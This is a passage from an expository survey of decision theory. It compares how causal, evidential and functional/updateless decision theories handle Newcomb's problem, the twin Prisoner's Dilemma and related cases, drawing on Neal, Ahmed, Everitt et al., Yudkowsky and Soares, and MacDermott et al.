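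The predictor may finish its prediction before the agent has heard of the problem. According to Neal, Spohn holds that the agent has already decided by then, because thinking about the question later only reveals a view it already held. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion.

Determinism doesn't answer this objection to Spohn. If Emmy is a deterministic program, her earlier state fixed what she will conclude, including any change of mind. But a state that leads to a decision is not yet a decision, and by the same argument, she would have made all her decisions when someone wrote her code. Spohn's model does explain why an agent that can choose its predisposition in advance should become a one-boxer. Applying it to an agent already facing the boxes means letting that agent choose as if it were setting its earlier state, which the usual causal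 model rules out.

### Predictors that could exist today

Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, thinks the long disagreement over Newcomb's problem comes from not explaining how the predictor works. In his view, the right causal answer depends on this.

He first describes a predictor that needs no new technology. It sorts people into categories by ordinary facts, such as whether they have studied philosophy or where they were born, and uses records of how often people in each category take one box. To gather accurate records, the predictor would have to trick an initial sample of people into believing the predictions were already reliable.

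In one of Neal's examples, people fall into two categories. The first contains 80% of people, of whom 5% take one box, and the second contains the other 20%, of whom 55% take one box. If the predictor always guesses the more common choice in a category, it correctly predicts about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it randomises some of its guesses, it can correctly predict about 77% of each group. That accuracy is far above 50.05%, the point at which conditioning and intervening start to give different answers.

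Some evidence suggests that people are predictable enough for this. Neal discusses an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem after a series of Prisoner's Dilemma questions. The experimenters had no working predictor, but they found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, since the experimenters chose the rule using the same 40 people.

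The chooser must also believe that the accuracy figure applies to her, given everything else she knows. If she knows her category and how the predictor treats it, she can work out the chance that the box is full before she chooses, and she learns nothing more from her choice. Neal shows that she can still learn from her choice if she knows too little to tell one category from another. Private knowledge, such as having thought of an unusual argument, is the main thing that could prevent this.

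To argue that such a chooser should take both boxes, Neal invents an *impersonal* Newcomb problem. The predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and leaves everyone's empty otherwise. The chooser learns that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and starts with even credences. If she takes one box and considers herself typical, her credence that one-boxers are the majority becomes

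(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The agent's choice is good evidence about what is in her opaque box. But everyone in the population has the same contents in their opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Neal makes a similar point about the Prisoner's Dilemma. If players from one population meet at random, defectors do $1,000 better on average than cooperators, even though each player's choice is evidence about what the others will choose.

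Neal then argues that the standard problem, in which the predictor relies on categories, has the same kind of causal structure. Many shared influences, such as upbringing or reading, might connect the chooser with the people in the records. He thinks that if she knew exactly which influences were at work, she should clearly take both boxes. Since this holds whatever the influences are, she should also take both when she doesn't know.

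The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects this last step in a reply to John Pollock. Pollock imagined that a gene explains the predictor's success. He argued that someone who knew which variant she had would take both boxes, so someone who didn't know should do the same. Ahmed answers that these are different problems, because her act is a sign of what is in the box only until a test tells her which variant she has. He argues that assuming this change doesn't matter amounts to assuming that EDT is false.

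Ahmed's reply seems right but limited. In the impersonal problem, one-boxing loses one of its attractions, because no one-boxer ever does better than a two-boxer from the same population. In the standard problem, one-boxers do better on average, so Neal still needs the premise that evidence without influence gives no reason to act. His examples make that premise more appealing but don't prove it.

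### A chooser who might be the simulation

Neal thinks a predictor with a very high accuracy, such as 99.99%, would have to work differently. A person's choice might depend on whether she happens to remember something or her pencil breaks while she is calculating. To foresee such things, the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts and surroundings in detail. Neal assumes *functionalism*, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, the simulation is conscious and its experience is just like hers, so while she deliberates, she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation.

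If she is real, taking one box instead of two costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, her choosing one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half and assumes that she wants the real person to get the money in either case. The causal advantage of one-boxing is then

0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

The calculation uses ordinary causation throughout, and its result hardly depends on the probability being one half. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff if her credence that she is the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001. But the argument depends much more on some of its other assumptions.

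One assumption is that the simulation cares about the real person's money. The simulation will presumably end soon after it chooses, so it gains nothing for itself. Neal acknowledges that if it were indifferent to the real person, the chooser should decide as though she were real, and CDT would again recommend two boxes. He finds this indifference bizarre, and perhaps incoherent, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither knows which one it is. His view is plausible, but it adds a claim about the chooser's values to CDT.

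Neal's argument also requires the simulation to be conscious. If it weren't, he says, the chooser would know she was real, and she should treat the predictor like one that uses categories and take both boxes. The right choice would then depend on whether the predictor had created an experience, even if its accuracy and the payoffs were the same. An unconscious simulation accurate enough to predict her would also reproduce her reasoning, including "I am conscious, so I am real". It would return "two boxes", and the predictor would leave the opaque box empty.

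A predictor may not need a simulation to be highly accurate. Neal's examples show that some people are hard to predict by other means, but a population might contain few of them. He discusses a story in which an oracle with a 99% success rate asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. He points out that if she knows how such students usually choose, she can infer that the box is empty, so this is not a true Newcomb problem. But a contestant who did not know the oracle's method could not make that inference. If the chooser is a program, a predictor might prove what it returns without running it, so the chooser could not be a simulation run by the predictor.

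Neal leaves open what a digital agent should do, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of it would be two conscious beings or one. His argument might otherwise seem to suit programs best, because a predictor can run them, as in Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem. Neal agrees that a predictor could copy a digital agent exactly and predict it perfectly if its surroundings were digital too.

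The number of simulations matters too. Neal considers a predictor that runs three imperfect simulations and follows the majority. If the chooser is sure that all her other versions will take one box, her own choice cannot change the majority. She has a one-in-four chance of being real, so one-boxing costs her $250 on average. Neal concludes that she should randomise, taking one box with a probability of about 0.9998. But if she is sure that the others will take two boxes, one-boxing again costs her $250 on average, so she takes two boxes as well. One-boxing looks better once she thinks that each of the others has more than about a 1 in 6,000 chance of taking one box.

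Uncertainty about who she is does not give Emmy a causal reason to cooperate in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma. She may not know which of the two players she is, but both are real and each collects her own money. Whichever one she is, defecting gets her $1,000 more and does not affect the other's choice. CDT recommends cooperating only if she cares enough about her twin's payoff. Neal's argument that a simulation should care about someone almost identical to it gives her some reason to care.

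## The evidential view counts everything the act is evidence for

An evidential decision theorist values an act by how welcome the news of it would be. When Emmy considers one-boxing, she asks what she should expect to find in the opaque box if she learns that she one-boxes. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, the philosopher Ahmed states the rule as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." An act can be good news because it causes something good or because it is a sign of something good, and both count equally.

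### The news value of an act

Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its standard form in *The Logic of Decision*, first published in 1965. In his system, everything the agent thinks about is a proposition, which one can picture as the set of possible worlds where it is true. "Emmy takes one box" is a proposition, and so is "the opaque box is full". The agent assigns each proposition a credence and a *news value*, or desirability, which measures how much the agent would like to learn that the proposition is true.

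Most propositions can be true in several ways. On Jeffrey's rule, which Schwarz sets out in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, the news value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B cannot both be true, then

V(A or B) = V(A) × P(A | A or B) + V(B) × P(B | A or B)

Applied to an act with several possible outcomes, the rule gives

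V(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × V(act and outcome)

For the student deciding whether to study, studying is evidence of a pass only because it affects the result, so its news value is 80, the same as its causal value.

An earlier theory by the statistician Leonard Savage weights the possible states of the world by credences that are the same for every act. It gives sensible results only if the agent believes the states are independent of its acts. Jeffrey's formula does not have this restriction, because its weights can differ between acts.

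### A theory of choice without causes

Ahmed (2014), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, argues that beliefs about causes have no special role in decisions. He grants for the sake of argument that causal relations exist, and asks what an agent gains by considering them when it chooses. An act that causes an outcome is normally also evidence for it, so conditioning on the act already takes that outcome into account. Ahmed relies largely on bets that he thinks causal reasoners would get wrong, but he also argues that EDT is simpler. An agent needs only its preferences between pieces of news to apply EDT, while CDT also requires hypotheses about the chance of each outcome under each act, which can be extremely detailed.

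In *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz replies that this comparison favours EDT because the comparison starts with preferences between pieces of news. One could start instead with preferences about how good it would be if a proposition were true. CDT would then be easy to state, and an agent would have to work out its evidential values from very detailed propositions. He calls the two theories tied on this point, though he agrees that EDT is conceptually simpler. He also denies that CDT requires a special theory of causation, since one can state CDT in terms of what would happen if the agent acted.

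EDT does not, however, confuse every correlation with a reason to act. Consider the barometer again. A fall in the mercury raises the chance of a storm to 0.8, but someone who wants a storm has no evidential reason to siphon out mercury. She has to condition on the act she is considering, and if people siphon barometers as often in good weather as in bad, then

P(storm | she siphons out mercury) = 0.2

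This equals the result of intervening on the mercury. The two results would differ if, for example, falling air pressure made people want to siphon mercury out of barometers.

### One box above an accuracy of 0.5005

In Newcomb's problem, let R again be the probability that the predictor is correct, whichever choice the agent makes. The news values are

One box: R × $1,000,000

Two boxes: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − R × $1,000,000

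One-boxing is better if R × $2,000,000 is greater than $1,001,000, which means that R must be above 0.5005.

| Predictor's accuracy | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The threshold is so low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. In Lewis's general formula, the predictor's accuracy has to exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the smaller prize divided by the value of the larger. If the opaque box might hold $10,000 instead of $1,000,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 55% of the time.

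Lewis's measure averages the predictor's accuracy over the two choices, so a predictor that always expects one-boxing scores 0.5. An agent facing that predictor should take both boxes, because its choice is no evidence of what the opaque box contains. Neal's category-based predictor was right about roughly 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. For a chooser who knows nothing more about her own case, one-boxing then has an expected payoff of $730,000 and two-boxing $111,000.

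The evidential theorist also needs an answer to the argument that two-boxing dominates. In a review of Ahmed's book, Weirich (2015), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes how the two sides restrict the principle differently. Causal theorists apply dominance when the act does not influence the states. Ahmed applies it only when the act is not evidence about the states, and this rules out "full" and "empty". One can instead divide the possibilities by whether the predictor is right, which has probability R for either act:

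| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates the other in this table. But a causal theorist would object to using the table, because the agent's choice affects whether the prediction was right. Each side's version of the dominance principle thus supports its own verdict, and Weirich concludes that dominance cannot decide the case.

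Ahmed's main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers get more on average, $979,000 more if the predictor is 99% accurate. According to Weirich, causal theorists generally reply that the situation rewards irrational people. Both sides agree that one-boxers end up richer but disagree about which comparison matters. Ahmed compares people who one-box with people who two-box, whereas a causal theorist compares what one person gets with what that same person would have got by choosing differently.

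### Cooperating with an imperfect twin

With the earlier payoffs, the twin Prisoner's Dilemma has the same threshold as Newcomb's problem. Emmy should cooperate if her twin's chance of matching her act, whichever she chooses, is above 0.5005. Lewis rejected cooperation, however alike the players were.

Less lopsided payoffs require a much closer match. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays 1, and that a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. If q is the probability that the players act alike, the news values are

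Cooperate: 3q

Defect: q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Cooperating is better when 7q > 5, or when q exceeds about 0.714. If each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the correlation coefficient between their acts is 2q − 1, which must exceed about 0.43. With the million-dollar payoffs, a correlation of just over 0.001 is enough.

Emmy might arrive at such a figure by asking how likely it is that the other player runs her program. Let this probability be s, and suppose that a player running some other program cooperates with probability b, independently of what Emmy does. Her own cooperation then suggests that the other player cooperates with probability s + (1 − s)b. If she defects, the probability is only (1 − s)b. Putting these into the payoffs gives cooperation the higher value when

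s > (1 + b)/(3 + b)

If strangers always defect, she should cooperate when the chance of facing her own program is above one third. If they always cooperate, the chance has to be above one half, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

The evidence in these cases comes from Emmy learning what her program does. If she already knew for certain that her program cooperates, she would already expect her twin to cooperate, and she would learn nothing more by cooperating. But she would have no usable probability for what her twin does if she defects.

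### One probability distribution for acts and events

EDT suits an agent that models itself as part of the world because it can treat its own act like any other event. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe an environment with a hidden state s, which can influence both the agent's act a and what it observes afterwards, e. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full. The two theories predict the observation in almost the same way:

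EDT: P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)

CDT: P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s)

The sums run over the possible hidden states. They differ only in their last term, because an evidential agent updates its beliefs about the hidden state based on its act.

The left-hand side of the first line is an ordinary conditional probability. An agent with a joint distribution over acts and events can calculate it without knowing which events cause which. MacDermott and colleagues point out that this also makes the necessary data easier to collect. The agent can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they chose and received, so EDT doesn't need an outside experimenter to assign acts at random.

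Everitt and colleagues also show that an evidential agent's choice does not depend on how the modeller divides uncertainty between the hidden state and chance. One could describe Newcomb's problem without a hidden state, saying only that one-boxing is followed by $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 and two-boxing by $1,000 with the same probability. The evidential agent still one-boxes. A causal agent using this description would one-box too, because the intervention has no hidden state to hold fixed. A causal theorist can fairly object that the description leaves out when the predictor filled the box. But an embedded agent then has to work out what belongs in the hidden state, and Everitt and colleagues call the general principle for doing so an open question.

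Ahmed claims more broadly that people's decision-making is as open to outside influence as their digestion, and that only EDT fully accommodates this. Some of his opponents follow the philosopher Frank Ramsey in holding that a deliberating agent must not treat the acts it is considering as evidence about the past. On that view, even an evidential theorist would take both boxes. But the restriction seems awkward for Emmy. If she watched another robot with her program take one box, she would infer that its opaque box was probably full, and she knows that her own act comes from the same program.

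Ahmed's objection to Ramsey does not refute CDT because, as Weirich notes, CDT is not committed to Ramsey's view. A causal theorist can accept that Emmy's choice is evidence about the box but deny that this gives her a reason to choose either way. Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that decision-makers should see themselves as part of the natural world, but he still favours CDT. EDT has the advantage here of requiring less of Emmy's model of the world, though this doesn't show that its advice is better.

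### Every option needs a probability

The joint distribution must give each act a probability above zero, or the 0/0 problem returns. Everitt and colleagues' model requires the agent to give each available act a positive probability in every hidden state, after any history that could occur in that state. Yet they also assume that the agent follows a deterministic policy, so it will only ever choose one act in each situation. The agent's model of itself is therefore slightly wrong, which they accept on the assumption that the model is accurate in the ways that matter.

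The conditional probabilities also have to be sensible. The description of Newcomb's problem ensures this by stipulating that the predictor is right with probability R even if the agent one-boxes. An embedded agent has to derive such a probability from its own beliefs, and the result can depend on how it expects to decide.

Suppose the predictor reads Emmy's program perfectly but cannot foresee hardware faults, which reverse her choice one time in a thousand. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that her program one-boxes, learning that she one-boxes would make her about 91% confident that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is then worth about $910,000 and two-boxing about $1,010. If she instead thinks the chance is one in ten million, learning that she one-boxes would almost certainly mean that a fault had occurred and the box was empty. One-boxing is then worth about $100 and two-boxing about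 $1,000, so she takes both boxes, as she expected.

Emmy conditions correctly in both cases, and the predictor and the payoffs are the same. She chooses differently because she starts with different beliefs about herself. This is the difficulty from the cosmic-ray example, and EDT has no rule of its own to rule out the second set of beliefs. Theorists have studied how agents might learn such beliefs in models of universal agents that predict their own acts.

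Conditioning uses only the correlations already in the agent's beliefs. If Emmy plays against a copy of her own source code, the two outputs must logically match, but she can use this only if her probability distribution links them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their causal-graph models leave out such logical connections. They conclude that neither their causal nor their evidential agents fully model themselves as part of the environment.

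### Sequences of acts

An embedded agent usually acts, observes something and then acts again. Everitt and colleagues found that EDT extends to such sequences in two natural ways. An *action-evidential* agent predicts its next observation by conditioning on what has happened so far and on its next act. A *policy-evidential* agent also conditions on the rest of its policy, meaning what it would do after each observation it might make. Both agents then value a policy step by step:

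V(now) = Σ P(next observation | evidence) × [U(next observation) + V(afterwards)]

In this formula, the evidence can be either the next act alone or the whole policy. CDT has only one extension, because intervening on a later act does not change the probability of anything before it.

Both kinds of evidential agent consider only policies that they would still want to follow when the time came. Without this restriction, a policy-evidential agent might plan to do something very out of character if it rained, and so make rain look unlikely. The restriction rules out this plan because the agent would have no reason to carry it out once it was raining.

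The same restriction matters if the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent's policy is to look and then take one box whatever is there. An action-evidential agent values this policy at $500,000, because looking is not evidence about the contents. A policy-evidential agent values it at $990,000, because the predictor probably expected an agent with that policy to take one box. But neither agent would follow the policy. Once the contents are visible, taking both boxes gains $1,000 and is no longer evidence that the opaque box is empty. Both agents therefore refuse to look, even though looking is free, and take one box.

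In Everitt and colleagues' main example of a disagreement, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent has a 50% chance of being infected. It can lose 4 units of utility to have a doctor remove the parasite, or stay at home and lose 10 if it is infected. An infected agent that stays at home meets a kitten with probability 0.2, and a healthy one always meets a kitten. Petting the kitten is worth 1. Infected agents pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2.

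An evidential agent that meets the kitten leaves it alone, because petting it would be evidence of infection, raising the probability from 1/21 to 4/9. Some evidential theorists would dispute this with the "tickle defence", which holds that the agent's urge to pet the kitten already provides all the evidence the act would. The agent must still decide whether to see the doctor.

For the action-evidential agent, staying at home is no evidence about the parasite. It gives a probability of 0.4 to being infected and meeting no kitten, and 0.6 to meeting one:

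0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (1/21) × (−10) ≈ −4.3

This is worse than −4, so the agent sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent conditions on staying at home and leaving any kitten alone. Its probability of being infected and meeting no kitten falls to 10/31:

(10/31) × (−10) + (21/31) × (1/21) × (−10) ≈ −3.5

This agent stays at home because, as Everitt and colleagues explain, it treats the fact that it would not pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, even before it meets one.

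The calculation does not quite match this explanation. In the model, the agent must make a second choice even if no kitten appears. This choice has no effect, and each option has a probability of one half, so conditioning on the policy rules out half the cases without a kitten but only 30% of the cases with one. All the cases without a kitten involve infection. Without the idle choice, staying at home is worth about −5.1 to the policy-evidential agent, and it too sees the doctor.

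The problem is that the model conditions on a policy by keeping every history in which the agent does not depart from it. These include histories in which the agent never meets a kitten and so cannot break a rule about kittens. The rule then holds trivially, as the logician's "if" did in the five-and-ten problem. To use its policy as evidence about what kind of agent it is, the agent needs a variable for its disposition that is defined whether or not a kitten appears.

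Suppose that 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy ones are disposed to leave kittens alone. An agent that conditions on having this disposition lowers its estimated chance of being infected from 0.5 to 0.2, so it values staying at home at 0.2 × (−10) = −2. The action-evidential agent still values staying at home at −4.3 and sees the doctor. The two versions now disagree for the reason Everitt and colleagues gave.

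## The logical view counts every place where the same decision is computed

A logical decision theorist treats a choice as settling what a computation returns. When Emmy considers one-boxing, she supposes that her way of deciding, applied to this problem, yields "one box". She then changes everything in her picture of the world that depends on this result. That includes her own act, any forecast somebody made by working through her reasoning, and the act of any twin who runs her program on the same problem.

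As under CDT, she asks what depends on her choice and holds the rest fixed, but she counts more things as dependent. Soares and Levinstein (2017) offer the slogan "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action" in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

### Two calculators and one sum

When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two distant calculators that are both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, although neither calculator affects the other. The link is weaker, but still exists, if one calculator might be faulty.

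Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of the dependence that the logical view counts. A scribe in Paris who copies down what her calculator displays would have written something else if it had displayed something else. A coincidental match doesn't count. If her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if she had bought a green one.

Yudkowsky (2010) argued in *Timeless Decision Theory* that a common cause, such as a shared factory, isn't enough to explain why the calculators agree. In his example, one calculator is in Mongolia and the other on Neptune, and both are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected both machines completely and trusts them to work. She hasn't done the multiplication, but she has heard that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she finds the two equally likely.

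If the machines' shared history were their only link, she would already have accounted for it by inspecting them, and she should treat the two displays as independent. She would then assign probability 0.25 to Mongolia showing 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168, and she would value a ticket paying $100 in that case at $25. Yudkowsky points out that a sensible person wouldn't pay 10 cents for it. To represent her beliefs correctly, the graph needs another variable for the result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays.

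Yudkowsky meant that uncertainty about a calculation behaves, in such a graph, like uncertainty about a common cause, not that numbers exert a force on electronics. An observer who knew every logical consequence of her beliefs would not need the extra variable, because she would already know the answer. Emmy needs one for her own decision. Her program and her situation settle what she will choose, but she usually doesn't know the result until she has finished deliberating.

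Both the program and its inputs have to match. Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, such as "multiply by 987", from a computation, such as "multiply 678 by 987". Only the computation always has the same result. Two robots with Emmy's code may therefore act differently if they face different problems.

### From superrationality to FDT

The idea that similar reasoners should take their similarity into account is older than these theories. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called it *superrationality*. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes it as the view that a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent because this makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too. An evidential theorist could accept this version of the argument. In a 1994 article, the philosopher David Gauthier contributed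 a different idea, which MacDermott and colleagues list among the proposals for choosing the best policy instead of the best act.

Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory* includes the shared reasoning in a causal graph. His 2009 post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarises the theory as choosing as though one controlled the output of the computation one implements, including the output of every other copy and simulation of it. The theory intervenes on the graph, as CDT does, but at a different point. According to *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, CDT cuts the act off from the agent's source code, and so also from the prediction. Timeless decision theory instead cuts the computation's output off from the conditions that produced it. The act and the prediction are both downstream of that cut, so they still vary together. Yudkowsky presented the theory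 as a formal version of superrationality.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had already posted an alternative, partly because he thought Yudkowsky was unlikely to publish his own theory soon. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asked what follows if a program S, given an input X, returns Y instead of Z. Any program that calls S with X will receive Y. The output also has consequences for programs that never call S but are logically related to it, such as one with different code that always gives the same output, or one that agrees with S only on certain inputs.

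Dai treated the physical universe as a program too, which may run S in many places. His agent looks for all the places where the universe calls S with its current input and picks the output that makes the whole program run best. It doesn't have to work out which of those places it occupies. It doesn't explicitly update its beliefs on what it has observed, which is why the theory became known as *updateless* decision theory. The agent judges what would follow from each output using a "mathematical intuition" that Dai left unspecified.

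By 2015, Soares and Fallenstein had described choosing policies and reasoning about logical counterfactuals as two recent insights to build on, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Soares and Levinstein present FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. They added a rule in the same notation as CDT's, so that the two could be compared term by term. To state this rule, they assumed that the agent already has a correct graph of what depends on what, including the logical connections.

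### How an FDT agent decides

Let P be Emmy's probability distribution, G her graph, and x what she has observed. On FDT, she decides as follows.

1. She includes a variable in the graph for the output of her decision function on her present inputs. Arrows lead from it to everything that depends on that output, such as her own act, a copy's act or a prediction.
2. For each act a, she sets this variable to a by intervention and recalculates everything downstream of it. Everything else keeps the probability it had.
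3. She works out the expected utility of the result:

   EU(a) = E[utility | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

4. She performs the act with the highest value.

She uses her observations to identify which output variable to set, because her decision function may return different acts for different inputs. Unlike a causal agent, she doesn't also condition on them. This difference matters when she can see the result of a prediction before she chooses.

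The procedure refers to itself, since G contains a variable for a function that takes G as an input. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this is harmless because Emmy can have a variable for the output without knowing its value, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself. An agent with a fixed function can still randomise. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of FDT, suggests treating a random number as one of the agent's inputs.

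### One box, whatever the agent expects to do

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output variable to Emmy's act and to the prediction. If the predictor is 99% accurate, setting the output to "one box" is worth $990,000 and setting it to "two boxes" is worth $11,000, so she takes one box. An evidential agent arrives at the same figures by conditioning, but its values can depend on how it expects to choose. Consider again the predictor that reads Emmy's program perfectly but can't foresee the hardware faults that reverse her choice one time in a thousand. An evidential agent that is almost certain its program two-boxes thinks that one-boxing would mean a fault and an empty box. An FDT agent sets the program's output instead:

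do(output = one box): 0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,001

do(output = two boxes): 0.999 × $1,000 + 0.001 × $0 = $999

Her credence that her program one-boxes appears nowhere in this calculation, so the belief that trapped the evidential agent has no effect.

Once Emmy realises that she will take one box, she can be 99% sure that the opaque box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this gives her no reason to switch to taking both, since the box is probably full because her function returns "one box". To consider taking both, she has to suppose that the function returns something else, and then the box is probably empty. She doesn't believe that her choice sends a signal into the past, but she thinks it is a mistake to imagine her act changing while an accurate forecast of it stays the same.

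The predictor doesn't have to run an exact copy of Emmy. Yudkowsky allows for an agent that is unsure whether the predictor's computation gives the same answer as its own. Let g be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise the predictor fills the box with some probability p, whatever Emmy's program returns. The term (1 − g) × p × $1,000,000 appears in the value of both choices, so it cancels out. This leaves g × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so she should take one box if g exceeds 0.001. If p is one half, g = 0.001 corresponds to a predictor accuracy of 0.5005, which is also the threshold at which an evidential agent switches to one-boxing.

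But a predictor's accuracy alone doesn't always settle what an FDT agent should do. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss predictors that build some representation of the agent, but Neal's category-based predictor only consults records of other people's choices. If those people reasoned as Emmy does, the prediction arguably depends, through their choices, on the computation she is carrying out. If their choices came from habits unrelated to her reasoning, the prediction doesn't depend on her output, and FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes. An evidential agent would take one box in either case, if its choice was good enough evidence of its category.

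In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, arrows run from the output variable to both players' acts. If Emmy sets the variable to "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. She therefore cooperates, even if she doesn't care about her twin's payoff.

### The three theories on one graph

MacDermott and colleagues compare the theories using *mechanised causal graphs*, where each ordinary variable has a *mechanism*, another variable that determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of an agent's act is the agent's *decision rule*, which determines what the agent does given what it observes. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow leads from the decision rule to the act. Another leads to the predictor's mechanism, which has an arrow to the prediction. The payoff depends on the act and the prediction.

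The theories differ in what they do to this graph:

EDT: E[utility | act, observations]

CDT: E[utility | do(act), observations]

FDT: E[utility | do(decision rule)]

For an evidential agent, the act is evidence about the decision rule, and therefore about the prediction. A causal agent's intervention cuts the arrow from the decision rule to the act and so removes that evidence. An FDT agent intervenes on the decision rule, and the effects reach the payoff through both the act and the prediction. (Yudkowsky and Soares's equation sets only the output for the current input, but they also prefer a version that chooses a whole policy.)

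In Newcomb's problem, the predictor studied the agent beforehand, so all the arrows can be ordinary causal ones. An agent that intervenes on its decision rule will therefore one-box even if it has no notion of logical dependence. Spohn argued for one-boxing in a similar way, by considering what causes the act as well as the act itself.

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a physical intervention on Emmy's decision rule is not enough to produce cooperation, because it leaves her twin's rule unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues get cooperation by letting the intervention change how the shared source code compiles wherever it runs. The twin's decision rule is then downstream of Emmy's in what they call a *logical-causal* graph.

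These two changes to CDT are independent, so an agent could adopt either alone. EDT can also evaluate decision rules instead of acts. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateless if it evaluates the decision rule without conditioning on the current observation, and they compare six theories on this basis. The table includes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor supplies the million if it predicts that the agent will one-box on seeing the money. The middle column shows the agent's choice when the million is there.

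| | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT makes the same choice as FDT with transparent boxes, so FDT's choice there comes from ignoring the observation, not from its view of dependence. Only the twin case requires a causal theorist to accept logical dependence.

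Updateless EDT agrees with FDT in every column, and it needs only correlations between decision rules and outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It seems to differ only on problems that philosophers suspect are ill-defined. This agreement makes it harder to argue for FDT from Newcomb's problem and the twins alone. FDT's defenders also need cases in which an agent should ignore some of the correlations that an evidential agent would use.

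### Counting predictions but not mere signs

The barometer example becomes such a case if low pressure also makes people want to siphon mercury. With the earlier figures unchanged, suppose they do it on half of the 20 low-pressure days and a tenth of the other 80. Siphoning is then evidence of low pressure. Given siphoning, the probability of low pressure is 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56, and the probability of a storm is about 0.47, compared with 0.2 overall.

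An evidential agent that wants a storm therefore has a reason to siphon, unless it has already learned about the pressure from its urge to siphon. An FDT agent has no such reason. Air pressure doesn't compute anyone's decision, so setting the output to "siphon" leaves the chance of a storm at 0.2. Yet the same agent one-boxes and cooperates with its twin. Yudkowsky and Soares present this combination as FDT's main attraction. They think EDT preserves too many correlations between an act and the world, and CDT too few.

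They also compare CDT's intervention, which changes the act but not the function that produces it, to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. The comparison is strongest for programs, which can run in several places at once. It is weaker for a person and a human predictor, because the predictor may have reached her forecast in a quite different way.

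The same reasoning extends to groups. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, voting costs an agent $1,000, and she receives $1,000,000 if she and nine others all vote. If all ten decide by the same computation, setting its output to "vote" is worth $999,000 to her and setting it to "stay at home" is worth nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten causal agents who knew they were all causal agents would stay at home unless they were already convinced that the others would vote, but with these payoffs a causal agent should vote if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the other nine all will. Causal agents can therefore all end up voting too, if each starts out thinking there is a small chance that the others will. FDT's advantage is that its agents don't depend on those starting beliefs, provided that they know they reason alike.

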